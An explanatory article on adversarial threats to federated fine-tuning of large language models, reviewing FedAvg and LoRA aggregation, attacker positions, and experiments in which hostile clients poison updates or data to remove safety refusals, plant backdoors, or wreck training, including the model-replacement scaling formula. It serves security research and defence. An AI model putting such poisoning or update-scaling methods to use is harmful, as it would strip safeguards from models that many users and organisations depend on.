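# Inherited adversarial vulnerabilities in federated large language models

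## How a language model is trained across many clients, and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model's parameters to a central *server*. The server combines the changes into a new version of the shared model and sends it out again. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the name in 2016, with mobile phones in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists keyboard software from both Google and Apple among the method's uses.

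Researchers began applying federated learning to large language models for a different reason. Much of the text that would improve these models, such as medical notes, legal files and company records, belongs to owners who cannot or will not share it. In *Federated Large Language Models*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to train on this text anyway and point out that most clients lack the hardware to train a model from scratch. Federated work on language models is therefore mostly fine-tuning, in which clients start from a pretrained *base model* and adapt it together.

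This arrangement makes training less secure because the server's operator cannot see the training data and so cannot check it for errors or sabotage. A weakness can enter through the base model, a client's data, or the changes a client sends back, and end up in the *global model* that all the clients then use.

### One round of federated fine-tuning

Avent and colleagues break a typical *round* of training into five steps. The server picks some of the available clients. These clients download the current global model and a program for training it. Each client runs the program, usually some form of gradient descent, on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters. The server collects the results and may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported. It then updates the global model, and the next round begins.

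The standard rule for combining the results is Federated Averaging, or *FedAvg*, which also comes from McMahan and colleagues. Suppose that $K$ clients take part in round $t$, that client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and that $n$ is the total across all $K$. If $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for client $k$'s parameters after local training, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

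It comes to the same thing to work with each client's *update*, the difference $\Delta^k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ between what it sends and what it received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta^{k}.$$

Three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records would have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rule does not account for the quality of an update, so a hostile update counts in proportion to its weight like any other. The weight depends on a record count, $n_k$, which the client normally reports and the server cannot verify directly.

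Clients' data rarely look alike. A tax office and a children's hospital write about different things in different words, so their updates push the parameters in different directions. Researchers call such data *non-IID*, for "not independent and identically distributed". Jiang and colleagues judge that non-IID data harm language models more than the smaller models used in earlier federated learning. Such data also make an attacker somewhat harder to detect, because an honest client with unusual data may send an unusual update too.

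### LoRA adapters

In plain FedAvg, every client sends back every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, each client downloads 14 gigabytes and uploads another 14 every round. The client also needs enough memory to compute gradients for the whole model. Few federations attempt this. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), a study of backdoors in federated instruction tuning, the main approach is now parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that train only a small set of parameters.

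The best-known method in the family is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix $W$ in the base model, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. Full fine-tuning would turn it into $W + \Delta W$, where all $d^2$ entries of $\Delta W$ are free to vary. LoRA freezes $W$ and restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d},\quad r \ll d.$$

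An input $x$ to that layer then produces $h = Wx + BAx$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Every client already holds the same frozen $W$, so clients upload only their $A$ and $B$. The server combines these and sends the combined pair to clients for the next round.

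There is a wrinkle in the combining. A server that averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately does not get the average of the clients' updates. With two clients of equal weight, that average would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The product of the averaged matrices is instead

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2),$$

and the two cross terms correspond to nothing that either client trained. If client 2 is hostile, three of the four terms contain a matrix of the attacker's choosing. It is not obvious that this helps the attacker, since the cross terms may be little more than noise. But attackers do work on the adapter directly: *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the hostile client perturbs its two low-rank matrices so that their product disrupts training.

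Freezing $W$ also means that no client trains the base model's own weights, so federated fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, including any faults they have. An adapter can offset a fault in $W$ but cannot remove it.

### Ten organisations or a hundred million phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish *cross-silo* federations, in which roughly 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks train together, from *cross-device* federations, which can include up to ten billion phones and other devices. These 2019 figures are only orders of magnitude. An organisation in a cross-silo federation has a known identity, is almost always online, and can take part in every round. In a cross-device federation, the server cannot rely on any particular device being available. It samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices that are idle and charging. At least 5 percent of these can be expected to drop out before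 the round ends, and most will probably never take part again.

This changes how much influence one dishonest client has. In a federation of ten equal organisations, a single hostile member supplies a tenth of the average in every round. If a server instead samples 1,000 phones per round from a population of 100 million, over 10,000 rounds it makes 10 million selections, an average of 0.1 per phone. A given phone most likely never takes part, and if it does, it supplies about a thousandth of that round's average. An attacker could gain more influence by controlling many phones or registering many fake ones.

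Several studies of federated language models consider federations with few clients. The clients in *ProtegoFed* are organisations. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) use ten clients by default in *FedSecurity*, a software benchmark for attacks and defences, on the grounds that federations between businesses usually have fewer than ten.

### What the attacks are called

The phrase "adversarial attack" causes confusion in this literature because papers define it differently. Avent and colleagues define it broadly, as any alteration of a federated model's training or use that aims to degrade its performance, but they acknowledge that others reserve it for attacks during use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also apply it to both training and deployment. Shayegani, Mamun and colleagues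 (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, start from the narrow sense, in which someone carefully manipulates an input to make a trained model give a wrong output, but their own scheme also includes poisoned training data. Jiang and colleagues list adversarial attacks separately from poisoning and backdoors, which makes sense only if the term has its narrow meaning.

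More specific terms are safer to use. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered at the time of use to make a trained model err, without changing the model's weights. NIST's glossary gives substantially the same definition.

A *jailbreak* makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues use the word only for attacks by prompt, and call the removal of refusals through further training "fine-tuning circumvention". Writers on federated learning use "jailbreak" more broadly. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* applies it to clients that train their local copies on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The difference matters because anyone who can prompt the model can attempt a jailbreak by prompt, whereas a jailbreak by training requires influence over some client's data or update.

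*Data poisoning* corrupts training data to change the trained model. *Model poisoning* manipulates the client's update directly. Model poisoning is at least as powerful, because poisoned data affects the server only through an update, and a client that can send any update could send that one. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly more powerful but knew of no formal result. NIST's terms match these, except that Vassilev and colleagues also treat tampering with a base model as model poisoning carried out through the supply chain.

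A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The term refers to the outcome, which an attacker can produce by poisoning data, poisoning updates, or tampering with the base model before the federation starts. Avent and colleagues use "backdoor" and "targeted attack" as synonyms and include cases with no added trigger, such as an image classifier that labels every green car a bird. In the NIST taxonomy, a backdoor must have a trigger, and attacks that change the answer on a few particular inputs are listed separately as *targeted poisoning*.

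In a *Byzantine attack*, a client sends arbitrary or faulty updates, usually to stop the global model from learning. The term comes from distributed computing, where a component with a Byzantine fault may output anything. Han and colleagues implement three versions, in which the hostile client sends all zeros, random numbers, or its honest result reflected through the global model. In the third version, if $w_g$ is the global model and $w_\ell$ the honest local one, the client sends $w_g + (w_g - w_\ell)$, which pushes training backwards. NIST's glossary has no entry for "Byzantine". The closest category in its taxonomy is model poisoning aimed at an "availability breakdown", where the model becomes useless to everyone.

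For attacks that seek a specific behaviour, researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs on which the attacked model does what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test inputs on which the attack worked}}{\text{all test inputs in the attack}}.$$

The inputs in the denominator vary with the attack. For a backdoor they contain the trigger, for a jailbreak they are harmful requests, and for adversarial examples they are the altered inputs. A rate of 80 percent for a backdoor is therefore not comparable to a rate of 80 percent for a jailbreak. Each rate should also be read against the same model's rate before the attack, because some models answer a good share of harmful requests without being attacked. A Byzantine attack usually has no target behaviour, and its effect appears as lower accuracy or higher *loss*, the error measure that training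 is meant to reduce.

### Who can change what, and who can see what

An attacker's options depend on where in the system the attacker stands.

| Attacker's place | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Base model supplier | The weights from which every client starts | The base model in full, but not the clients' data or updates |
| Data source, such as a user whose text a client collects | Part of the training data of one or more clients, honest ones included | Its own contributions, and usually not the model's parameters |
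| Client | Its own data, its local training, and the update it sends | The whole global model in each round it joins, but not other clients' data |
| Server | The global model, the combining rule, the choice of clients and the training program | Every global model and, unless cryptography hides them, every client's update, but no raw data |
| End user | Only the input at the time of use | The model's answers, and the weights too if they are public or the user is also a client |

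The base model supplier acts before the federation exists, but later training may not remove its tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which backdoors in a pretrained model persisted after downstream users fine-tuned it, and others in which they persisted after additional safety training.

Data sources are easy to overlook because work in this field usually assumes a few hostile clients among many honest ones. *ProtegoFed* considers malicious users who supply text to the organisations that act as clients. Such users can spread poisoned examples across every client's dataset, leaving no hostile client to find. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) similarly concludes that a practical and potent threat may come from untrusted data held by honest clients.

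Clients have the widest choice of methods. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) lists model poisoning, backdoors and attempts to infer other participants' private data from gradients. Clients also receive the model's parameters in every round they join. Security researchers call an attacker who can inspect the parameters *white-box* and one who can only send queries *black-box*. Avent and colleagues therefore treat white-box access as the normal assumption. A phone that took part once, months ago, has a stale copy of the model, but that is still far more than an outsider gets from a closed commercial model.

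Most research assumes that the server is honest or at worst curious. A curious server can try to reconstruct training data from the updates it receives. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, blocks this by revealing only the sum of the updates, but it also hides any suspicious update from an honest operator. Avent and colleagues note that a compromised server can easily mount both targeted and untargeted attacks, since it holds the model. Han and colleagues also consider an outsider who intercepts traffic between client and server. An outsider who can alter that traffic has roughly the powers of a client, without needing to join.

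An end user can change only the model's input and so seems to be the weakest attacker, unless they have also taken part in training as a client. A client can keep a copy of the global model and later, as a user, search for adversarial examples with full access to the parameters and no time pressure. This attack doesn't require sending the server any dishonest updates.

### The 2023 survey and its one experiment

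Shayegani and colleagues were early in treating federated language models as a target. Their survey groups them with other complex systems open to adversarial attack, including language models that query databases or act through other software, and describes research on all of these as less advanced than research on single models. In federated learning, the survey distinguishes crafted inputs, with small changes that lead the global model to a wrong prediction, from Byzantine attacks on the training process. However, its example of an adversarial attack on a federated language model is a Byzantine attack rather than a crafted input.

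The experiment comes from Han and colleagues, whose software the survey calls FedMLSecurity. They trained Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset. In each round, one of the seven clients was hostile and sent random numbers instead of trained weights. Shayegani and colleagues report a resulting test loss between 8 and 14 during training. Han and colleagues plot the curve and describe the increase as significant. They also found that a combining rule that kept only two of the seven submissions countered the attack effectively.

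If that loss is the usual cross-entropy per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), the attacked model was predicting about as well as blind guessing, and at its worst it did worse. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$.

That is strong evidence that one client in seven can wreck an undefended federation, but the experiment did not test adversarial examples, and its result would have been the same if Pythia had been immune to them. The model failed on ordinary questions because its weights were full of noise. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail even though its weights are sound and it handles ordinary questions well. Discarding odd submissions helped because the damage arrived in a submission, but it would not stop a user who types a crafted prompt,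 because that user submits nothing to the server.

Han and colleagues also ran a backdoor attack on BERT, an older and smaller language model, using a news-classification task with one hostile client in ten. A backdoor is closer to a hidden fault that a global model might carry into use, but this attack also worked through the hostile client's update. So the survey's claim that crafted inputs threaten federated language models may well be right, but it needs other evidence.

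### Three senses of "inherit"

The word "inherit" is also used loosely. A vulnerability that a global model is said to inherit may already have been in the base model, for example as a backdoor the supplier planted or a weak spot in the original safety training. Every client receives it when training starts, and it can reach the finished model even if all the clients are honest. Testing the base model before federated training begins is the way to look for it.

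"Inherited" can also describe a fault that a client's training added. In this case the base model did not have the fault, and poisoned data or a manipulated update introduced it into the average. The natural test is to train once with the suspect client or data and once without, and see whether the fault appears only in the first run. Han and colleagues' Byzantine experiment fits this sense, although "inherit" is a strange word for damage that is obvious from the model's first answer.

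In the remaining sense, the models share a susceptibility that nobody planted. The global model, the clients' local copies and the base model have most of their weights in common, so an input that fools one of them may fool the others. An attacker can therefore craft an input against the copy at hand and try it on the rest. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack *transferable* if it carries over to other models, and they report that some prompts optimised on open models also work on closed ones. Testing for this requires crafted inputs and at least two models, and the experiment that the 2023 survey cites used neither.

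The three can overlap. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker might corrupt training to make the finished model easier to fool later. A test that checked only for triggers would miss this added weakness.

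## The view that the global model takes on the faults of its clients

Many researchers in this field hold that the global model takes on whatever faults its clients train into it, because it is little more than the average of their models. A fault counts as inherited here if the base model lacked it and a client's training added it. Support for this view comes from the arithmetic of averaging and from attack experiments published between 2024 and 2026. In those experiments, a minority of hostile clients made federated language models answer harmful requests, and the damage was usually far larger than those clients' share of the average.

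### A hostile client's share of the average

If ten clients have equal amounts of data and three of them are hostile, FedAvg gives each update a weight of 0.1, so 30 percent of the averaged update comes from hostile clients.

If the server samples only three of the ten clients in each round, 30 percent is the long-run average hostile share. About 29 percent of rounds will contain no hostile client, 52.5 percent will contain one, and 18 percent will contain two or three, enough to outnumber the honest clients.

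A client can also claim more than its weight by enlarging its update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this *model replacement*. Suppose that all $K$ clients take part and that the attacker wants the next global model to be $X$. The attacker sends

$$\Delta^{\text{hostile}} = K\,(X - w_t),$$

and the factor $K$ cancels the weight of $1/K$ that FedAvg applies:

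$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} \Delta^k.$$

When training has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel one another, so the new global model is close to $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier and a small next-word predictor, multiplying the hostile update by 100 in both. One hostile client, selected in one round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent without hurting accuracy on the main task. The rate declined over later rounds. In a word-prediction federation of about 80,000 people, 8 hostile participants were enough for a 50 percent success rate. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number needed with poisoned data alone, but its results section gives 2.5 percent of participants, or about 2,000.

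Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, got a similar result with one hostile client in ten. The client multiplied its update by ten, and after three rounds the global model confidently labelled a chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker while remaining accurate overall. A server can weaken attacks that simply enlarge an update by capping the size of updates, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) explains. However, an attacker can also train an update that fits under the cap.

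Both of the 2018 papers found that poisoned data had little effect without enlargement. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attributed this to averaging, which cancels most of what the hostile client contributes. That makes the later results on language models more surprising, because the hostile clients in the main experiments trained on bad data in the ordinary way and sent back the result without enlarging it.

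### What separate averaging does to LoRA adapters

Most of these experiments use LoRA adapters, whose $A$ and $B$ matrices the server usually averages separately. The two-client expansion given earlier extends to $K$ clients as

$$\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i} B_i\Big)\Big(\frac1K\sum_{j} A_j\Big) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} B_iA_j ,$$

so a client's own product has a weight of $1/K^2$. For ten clients that is a hundredth instead of a tenth, and it looks as if LoRA dilutes an attacker ten times more than plain averaging would.

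The rest of the sum consists of cross terms, which *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls "chimeric". If they were pure noise, the apparent dilution would be real. But all clients start a round from the same $A$, and if local training moves it only a little, then $B_iA_j$ is nearly the same as $B_iA_i$. Client $i$'s matrix $B_i$ appears in $K$ of the products, each with a weight of $1/K^2$, and together these come to about

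$$K\cdot\frac{1}{K^2}\,B_iA = \frac1K\,B_iA .$$

Let $A$ and $B$ be single numbers instead of matrices, with $A$ starting at 1.00. The honest client finishes with $B = 0.10$ and $A = 1.02$, and the hostile one with $B = 0.50$ and $A = 0.98$. Their products are 0.102 and 0.490, which average 0.296. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately and then multiplying gives $0.30 \times 1.00 = 0.300$. The hostile client's own product contributes 0.1225 of this, and its $B$ paired with the honest client's $A$ contributes another 0.1275. The total of 0.25 is about half of 0.49, so the hostile client has about the same one-half weight as when the products are averaged.

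Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, give the general expansion. Let a round start from $(B, A)$ and let client $i$ finish at $(B + \Delta B_i,\; A + \Delta A_i)$. With equal weights, and bars for averages over clients, the two rules give

$$\text{separate averaging:}\quad BA + \overline{\Delta B}\,A + B\,\overline{\Delta A} + \overline{\Delta B}\;\overline{\Delta A},$$

$$\text{averaging the products:}\quad BA + \overline{\Delta B}\,A + B\,\overline{\Delta A} + \overline{\Delta B\,\Delta A}.$$

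They differ only in the last term, which multiplies two changes together and so is small when the changes are small. In the terms they share, every client has a weight of exactly $1/K$. Ma and colleagues note that the gap can widen when clients take more local steps or hold very different data.

Some evidence suggests that the $A$ matrices stay close together. In *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, separately on three clients' data. The trained $A$ matrices were more alike across clients than the $B$ matrices, and the $B$ matrices grew less alike as the clients' data diverged. However, all three clients were honest, and a hostile client could send an $A$ far from the common start. For an attacker who only trains on bad data, $1/K$ is probably the right figure.

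More accurate averaging would not remove a hostile client's share of the global model. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the products of the clients' LoRA matrices exactly, which fixes a hostile client's weight at $1/K$ for $K$ clients. To do this, it adds the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averages to the frozen weight matrix. The base weights then contain part of every client's contribution, including a hostile client's, so deleting the adapter no longer restores the original model.

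### Three hostile clients out of ten

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) reported the first experiment on the safety of federated language models. Ye and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for 100 rounds on the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. There were ten clients with 500 examples each, and the server sampled three clients per round. Seven clients held real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three hostile clients held harmful requests paired with harmful answers, taken either from BeaverTails, a public dataset that human annotators have labelled for safety, or from MaliciousGen, a set that Ye and colleagues generated with another language model.

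Ye and colleagues measured safety by giving the finished model the harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. MD-Judge, a language model, then classified each reply as safe or unsafe. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, 66.15% of replies were classified as safe without an attack, 25.96% when the hostile clients used BeaverTails, and 11.35% when they used MaliciousGen. With WildChat as the honest data, the figures were 43.27% without an attack, 12.31% with BeaverTails, and 5.78% with MaliciousGen.

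A test of general helpfulness would not have detected most of this. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary questions out of 10, the LMSYS-Chat model scored 4.19 without an attack and 4.14 and 4.19 with the two kinds of hostile data. The attack also worked when half of the honest clients' data were programming exercises, lowering the safety score from 42.12 to 7.50. The number of clients made little difference with the hostile share still at 30 percent. When Ye and colleagues repeated the attack at that share, the safety score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100.

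The starting model, a pretrained Llama-2-7B, had no safety training, so the federation had no established refusals to lose. The figure of 66.15 in the run without an attack reflects caution that the model learned largely during federated training, from chatbots' refusals in the honest clients' data. The model evidently learned less caution from WildChat, since it gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests with no attacker present. The hostile clients kept the global model from learning to refuse, but the experiment does not test whether they could have removed refusals that were already there.

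Even so, the set-up is normal for the field. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) explains that work on federated safety usually assumes that clients do the safety training during the federation, because later fine-tuning weakens whatever safety the starting model had.

### How the damage grows with the hostile share

*Safe-FedLLM* repeats the experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and varies the number of hostile clients from none to five out of ten. It uses the same datasets as Ye and colleagues and also samples three clients per round for 100 rounds, but its adapters are smaller, with a rank of 8 instead of 32. The table gives the MD-Judge safety score, in percent, after training with plain FedAvg.

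| Model | Hostile data | Honest data | 0% hostile | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 20.77 | 14.81 | 7.31 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | WildChat | 53.85 | 10.58 | 7.88 | 6.54 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 75.77 | 15.96 | 12.31 | 10.77 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MaliciousGen | WildChat | 52.69 | 6.54 | 5.77 | 5.96 | 4.42 |
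| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 96.15 | 66.92 | 44.23 | 39.81 | 24.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | WildChat | 95.00 | 51.92 | 37.69 | 23.46 | 14.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 96.73 | 49.81 | 31.35 | 19.04 | 13.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousGen | WildChat | 95.77 | 32.31 | 26.35 | 25.58 | 15.38 |

Most of Llama's decline comes with the first two hostile clients. In the first row, they cut the score from 75.77 to 20.77, a loss of 73 percent. When two clients in ten are hostile and the server samples three, almost half of the rounds contain no hostile client, but this did not protect the model. Three more hostile clients lowered the score by only another 13 points because it was already so low.

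Qwen held up better, losing between 30 and 66 percent of its score with two hostile clients and declining more steadily as more were added. Without an attack, it scored about 96 whichever honest data was used, while Llama's score depended heavily on that data. This suggests that much of Qwen's caution predated the federated training, while Llama had to learn it there.

Some differences between neighbouring cells are not meaningful. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the rise from 7.31 to 7.69 in the first row amounts to two answers. Runs without hostile clients also differ by up to about a point when the honest data are the same, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The table goes straight from 0 to 20 percent, so it omits the steepest part of Llama's curve.

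The measured damage also depends on how the answers are scored. *Safe-FedLLM* reports a cruder measure, which searches each answer for tell-tale phrases. On this measure, the score of the model in the first row fell from 90.77 to 60.77 with 20 percent hostile clients and to 45.77 with 50 percent. Those are losses of about a third and a half, so the damage at 50 percent was no more than proportional to the hostile share. MD-Judge is probably more reliable, because an answer that opens with a stock apology and then helps anyway can pass a phrase search. But the claim that damage far exceeds the hostile share is much stronger on MD-Judge than on the phrase search.

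### Why two clients in ten can do so much

A weight of 20 percent for hostile clients mainly limits how fast they can damage the global model. Each round adds the averaged update to a model that already contains the previous rounds' updates, so the hostile changes accumulate if the honest clients do nothing to reverse them. In that case, the attack takes about five times as long but ends up no weaker.

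A simple model shows how the two sides balance. Let $s$ measure the global model's behaviour on harmful requests, from 0 for a model trained only by honest clients to 1 for one trained only by hostile clients. In each round, suppose that hostile training alone would close a fraction $a$ of the remaining distance to 1, and that honest training alone would close a fraction $b$ of the distance back to 0. With a hostile share of $p$,

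$$s_{t+1} = s_t + p\,a\,(1 - s_t) - (1-p)\,b\,s_t ,$$

and this settles at

$$s^* = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If the two sides pull equally hard ($a = b$), the damage equals the share, $s^* = p$. If the honest pull is only a tenth as strong as the hostile one, shares of 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent lead to damage of 71, 81, 87 and 91 percent. The first row of the table shows losses of 73, 80, 90 and 90 percent. This match is closer than expected from such a crude model, but fitting one adjustable number to four points cannot prove a mechanism. To fit the Qwen results on the same data, the honest pull would have to be a little under half as strong as the hostile one.

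Honest clients do little to counteract hostile ones because, as Ye and colleagues point out, ordinary instruction data and harmful data teach much the same habit of answering requests directly and in detail. Only the refusals in an honest client's data teach the opposite. Neither Ye and colleagues nor *Safe-FedLLM* reports how common these refusals are. If one honest example in twenty were a refusal, eight honest clients with 500 examples each would contribute 200 refusals, against 1,000 harmful answers from two hostile clients. The hostile clients would then hold a fifth of all the data but five-sixths of the data on how to treat a harmful request.

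The helpfulness scores are consistent with this. In the first row's runs, the MT-Bench score rose from 2.72 without an attack to 3.34 with half the clients hostile, so the hostile data did not keep the model from learning to answer ordinary questions. The same reasoning explains why poisoned data had so little effect in the 2018 experiments. Hostile clients were a much smaller part of the federation in those experiments, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the model forgot a backdoor faster when honest clients' data resembled its trigger.

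If faults spread because honest clients do little to counter them, it should not matter whether a fault makes the model more compliant or less. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* describes an attack in which hostile clients train a federated Llama-2-7B to refuse requests on one chosen topic. The global model learned to refuse these requests, and its refusal rate rose with the proportion of hostile clients. Honest clients with few examples on that topic would do little to counter the attack. When 20 percent of clients were hostile, the model's general helpfulness and safety also began to decline, which the paper attributes to the smaller amount of honest and safety data.

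### Models that already refuse harmful requests

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) started with models that already had safety training, which Ye and colleagues did not do. The four models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The federation had 15 clients, all of which took part in every round. Depending on the experiment, none, one or five were hostile and trained on unsafe examples from BeaverTails. The honest clients trained on medical exam questions (MedQA) or mathematics problems (MetaMathQA). Li and colleagues required the hostile clients to follow the normal training procedure, so each had a weight of 1/15, or 6.7 percent.

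They compared three kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. LoRA trained 40 million parameters in Llama-2-7B-Chat, or 0.59 percent of the total. (IA)³, which multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned scaling factors, trained 0.6 million, or 0.009 percent. LayerNorm tuning, which adjusts only the scaling factors in the model's normalisation layers, trained 0.3 million, or 0.004 percent.

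Before fine-tuning, all four models had attack success rates below 4 percent. Under attack, the rate passed 70 percent by round 20 in most cases with LoRA, and typically reached 40 to 60 percent with (IA)³ and LayerNorm tuning. The hostile clients had therefore removed refusals the models already had, which is a stronger result than preventing a model from learning to refuse. Li and colleagues' summary figures do not separate the results for one hostile client from those for five.

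LoRA probably resisted the attack poorly because it learns well. It was the only method that reliably improved the models' accuracy on the medical questions, while the other two sometimes lowered it. The capacity that helps a method learn the clients' task also helps it learn the attack. But the other two methods were not safe either, and a few hundred thousand scaling factors were enough to undo much of a model's safety training.

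The comparison also gives some evidence on whether separate averaging dilutes hostile LoRA updates to $1/K^2$. Scaling factors are single vectors and average exactly, with no cross terms, so each client has a weight of exactly $1/K$ under (IA)³ and LayerNorm tuning. If LoRA updates were diluted to $1/K^2$, LoRA should have been the hardest of the three to attack. It was the easiest, although its larger number of trainable parameters may hide some dilution.

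Li and colleagues give exact figures for one model, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA, when three of 15 clients were hostile. Under plain averaging, its attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 1.3 percent to 83.5 percent when the honest clients trained on medical questions, to 49.5 percent when they trained on mathematics, and to 77.5 percent when half of them trained on each. The hostile share was 20 percent every time, so the honest data must account for much of the difference.

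Exam questions contain few if any refusals, so in the simple model above the honest pull $b$ should be close to zero, and a change in the model's safety should persist after the attack ends. Li and colleagues came close to testing this. Three hostile clients joined nine honest ones for the first few rounds and then left. Within five rounds, the attack success rate rose as high as 57 percent on the AdvBench benchmark and 65 percent on JailbreakBench. It hardly changed in the following rounds, when only the honest clients trained on medical questions.

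That result makes even one hostile client in 15 a serious threat. Over 20 rounds of 50 local steps, the client's 6.7 percent weight adds up to about 67 steps of harmful training at full weight, or about 270 examples at Li and colleagues' batch size. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) summarises earlier work on single models in which a few well-chosen harmful examples were enough to undo safety training.

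### Runs with no hostile clients

Ordinary fine-tuning might have caused some of the damage attributed to hostile clients. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that, outside federated learning, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful intent. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety on some types of harm than on others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines a related effect, in which training a model to answer harmless requests that it wrongly refuses can, under some conditions, make it answer harmful requests too. A federation of entirely honest clients could presumably lose some of its safety in the same way, and it would be odd to call that a fault inherited from a client.

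The runs with no hostile clients are therefore the proper baseline for Li and colleagues' results, and subtracting them would give the attackers' contribution. Li and colleagues plot these runs as curves but do not report the numbers. They write that attack success rates rose as fine-tuning went on, "especially" with hostile clients present, so the rates may also have risen somewhat without them.

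Their tests of robust aggregation give an indirect estimate. One combining rule, ClippedClustering, kept the three hostile clients from having much effect on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct when all the honest clients trained on medical questions. The finished model gave harmful answers to 0.0 percent of AdvBench requests and 1.9 percent of JailbreakBench requests, against 1.3 percent on both before training. Its accuracy on medical questions still rose by 6.8 points, compared with 7.6 under plain averaging, so the honest updates were still affecting the model. When the honest clients trained on mathematics, the rates were 3.0 and 3.5 percent, but accuracy rose by only 1.0 point instead of 3.5, so the honest training may have had less effect.

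For this model and these tasks, honest fine-tuning seems to have added about two percentage points at most, and the hostile clients caused nearly all of the rise to 83.5 percent on medical questions. However, exam questions are narrow, and the losses in the 2023 experiments occurred with broad instruction data. A federation that trains a general-purpose assistant could have a higher baseline, in which case hostile clients would account for a smaller share of the damage.

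## The view that averaging dilutes attacks in large federations

The attacks on large language models in the previous section took place in federations of 10 to 100 clients, and in most of them at least a fifth of the clients were hostile. Some researchers consider that share unrealistic. They argue that an attacker could control only a tiny fraction of the clients in a federation of millions, and that averaging would shrink that fraction's contribution to almost nothing. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made a detailed case for this view. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs a very large federation.

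### How many clients an attacker could control

The attacks that Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed assumed that up to 25 percent of clients were hostile, and the defences assumed up to 50 percent. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. An attacker who wants to send manipulated updates has to break into each phone's operating system. At about $25 per phone, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-abuse checks and keep the hostile code compatible with changes to the app. Engineers capable of this might prefer to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

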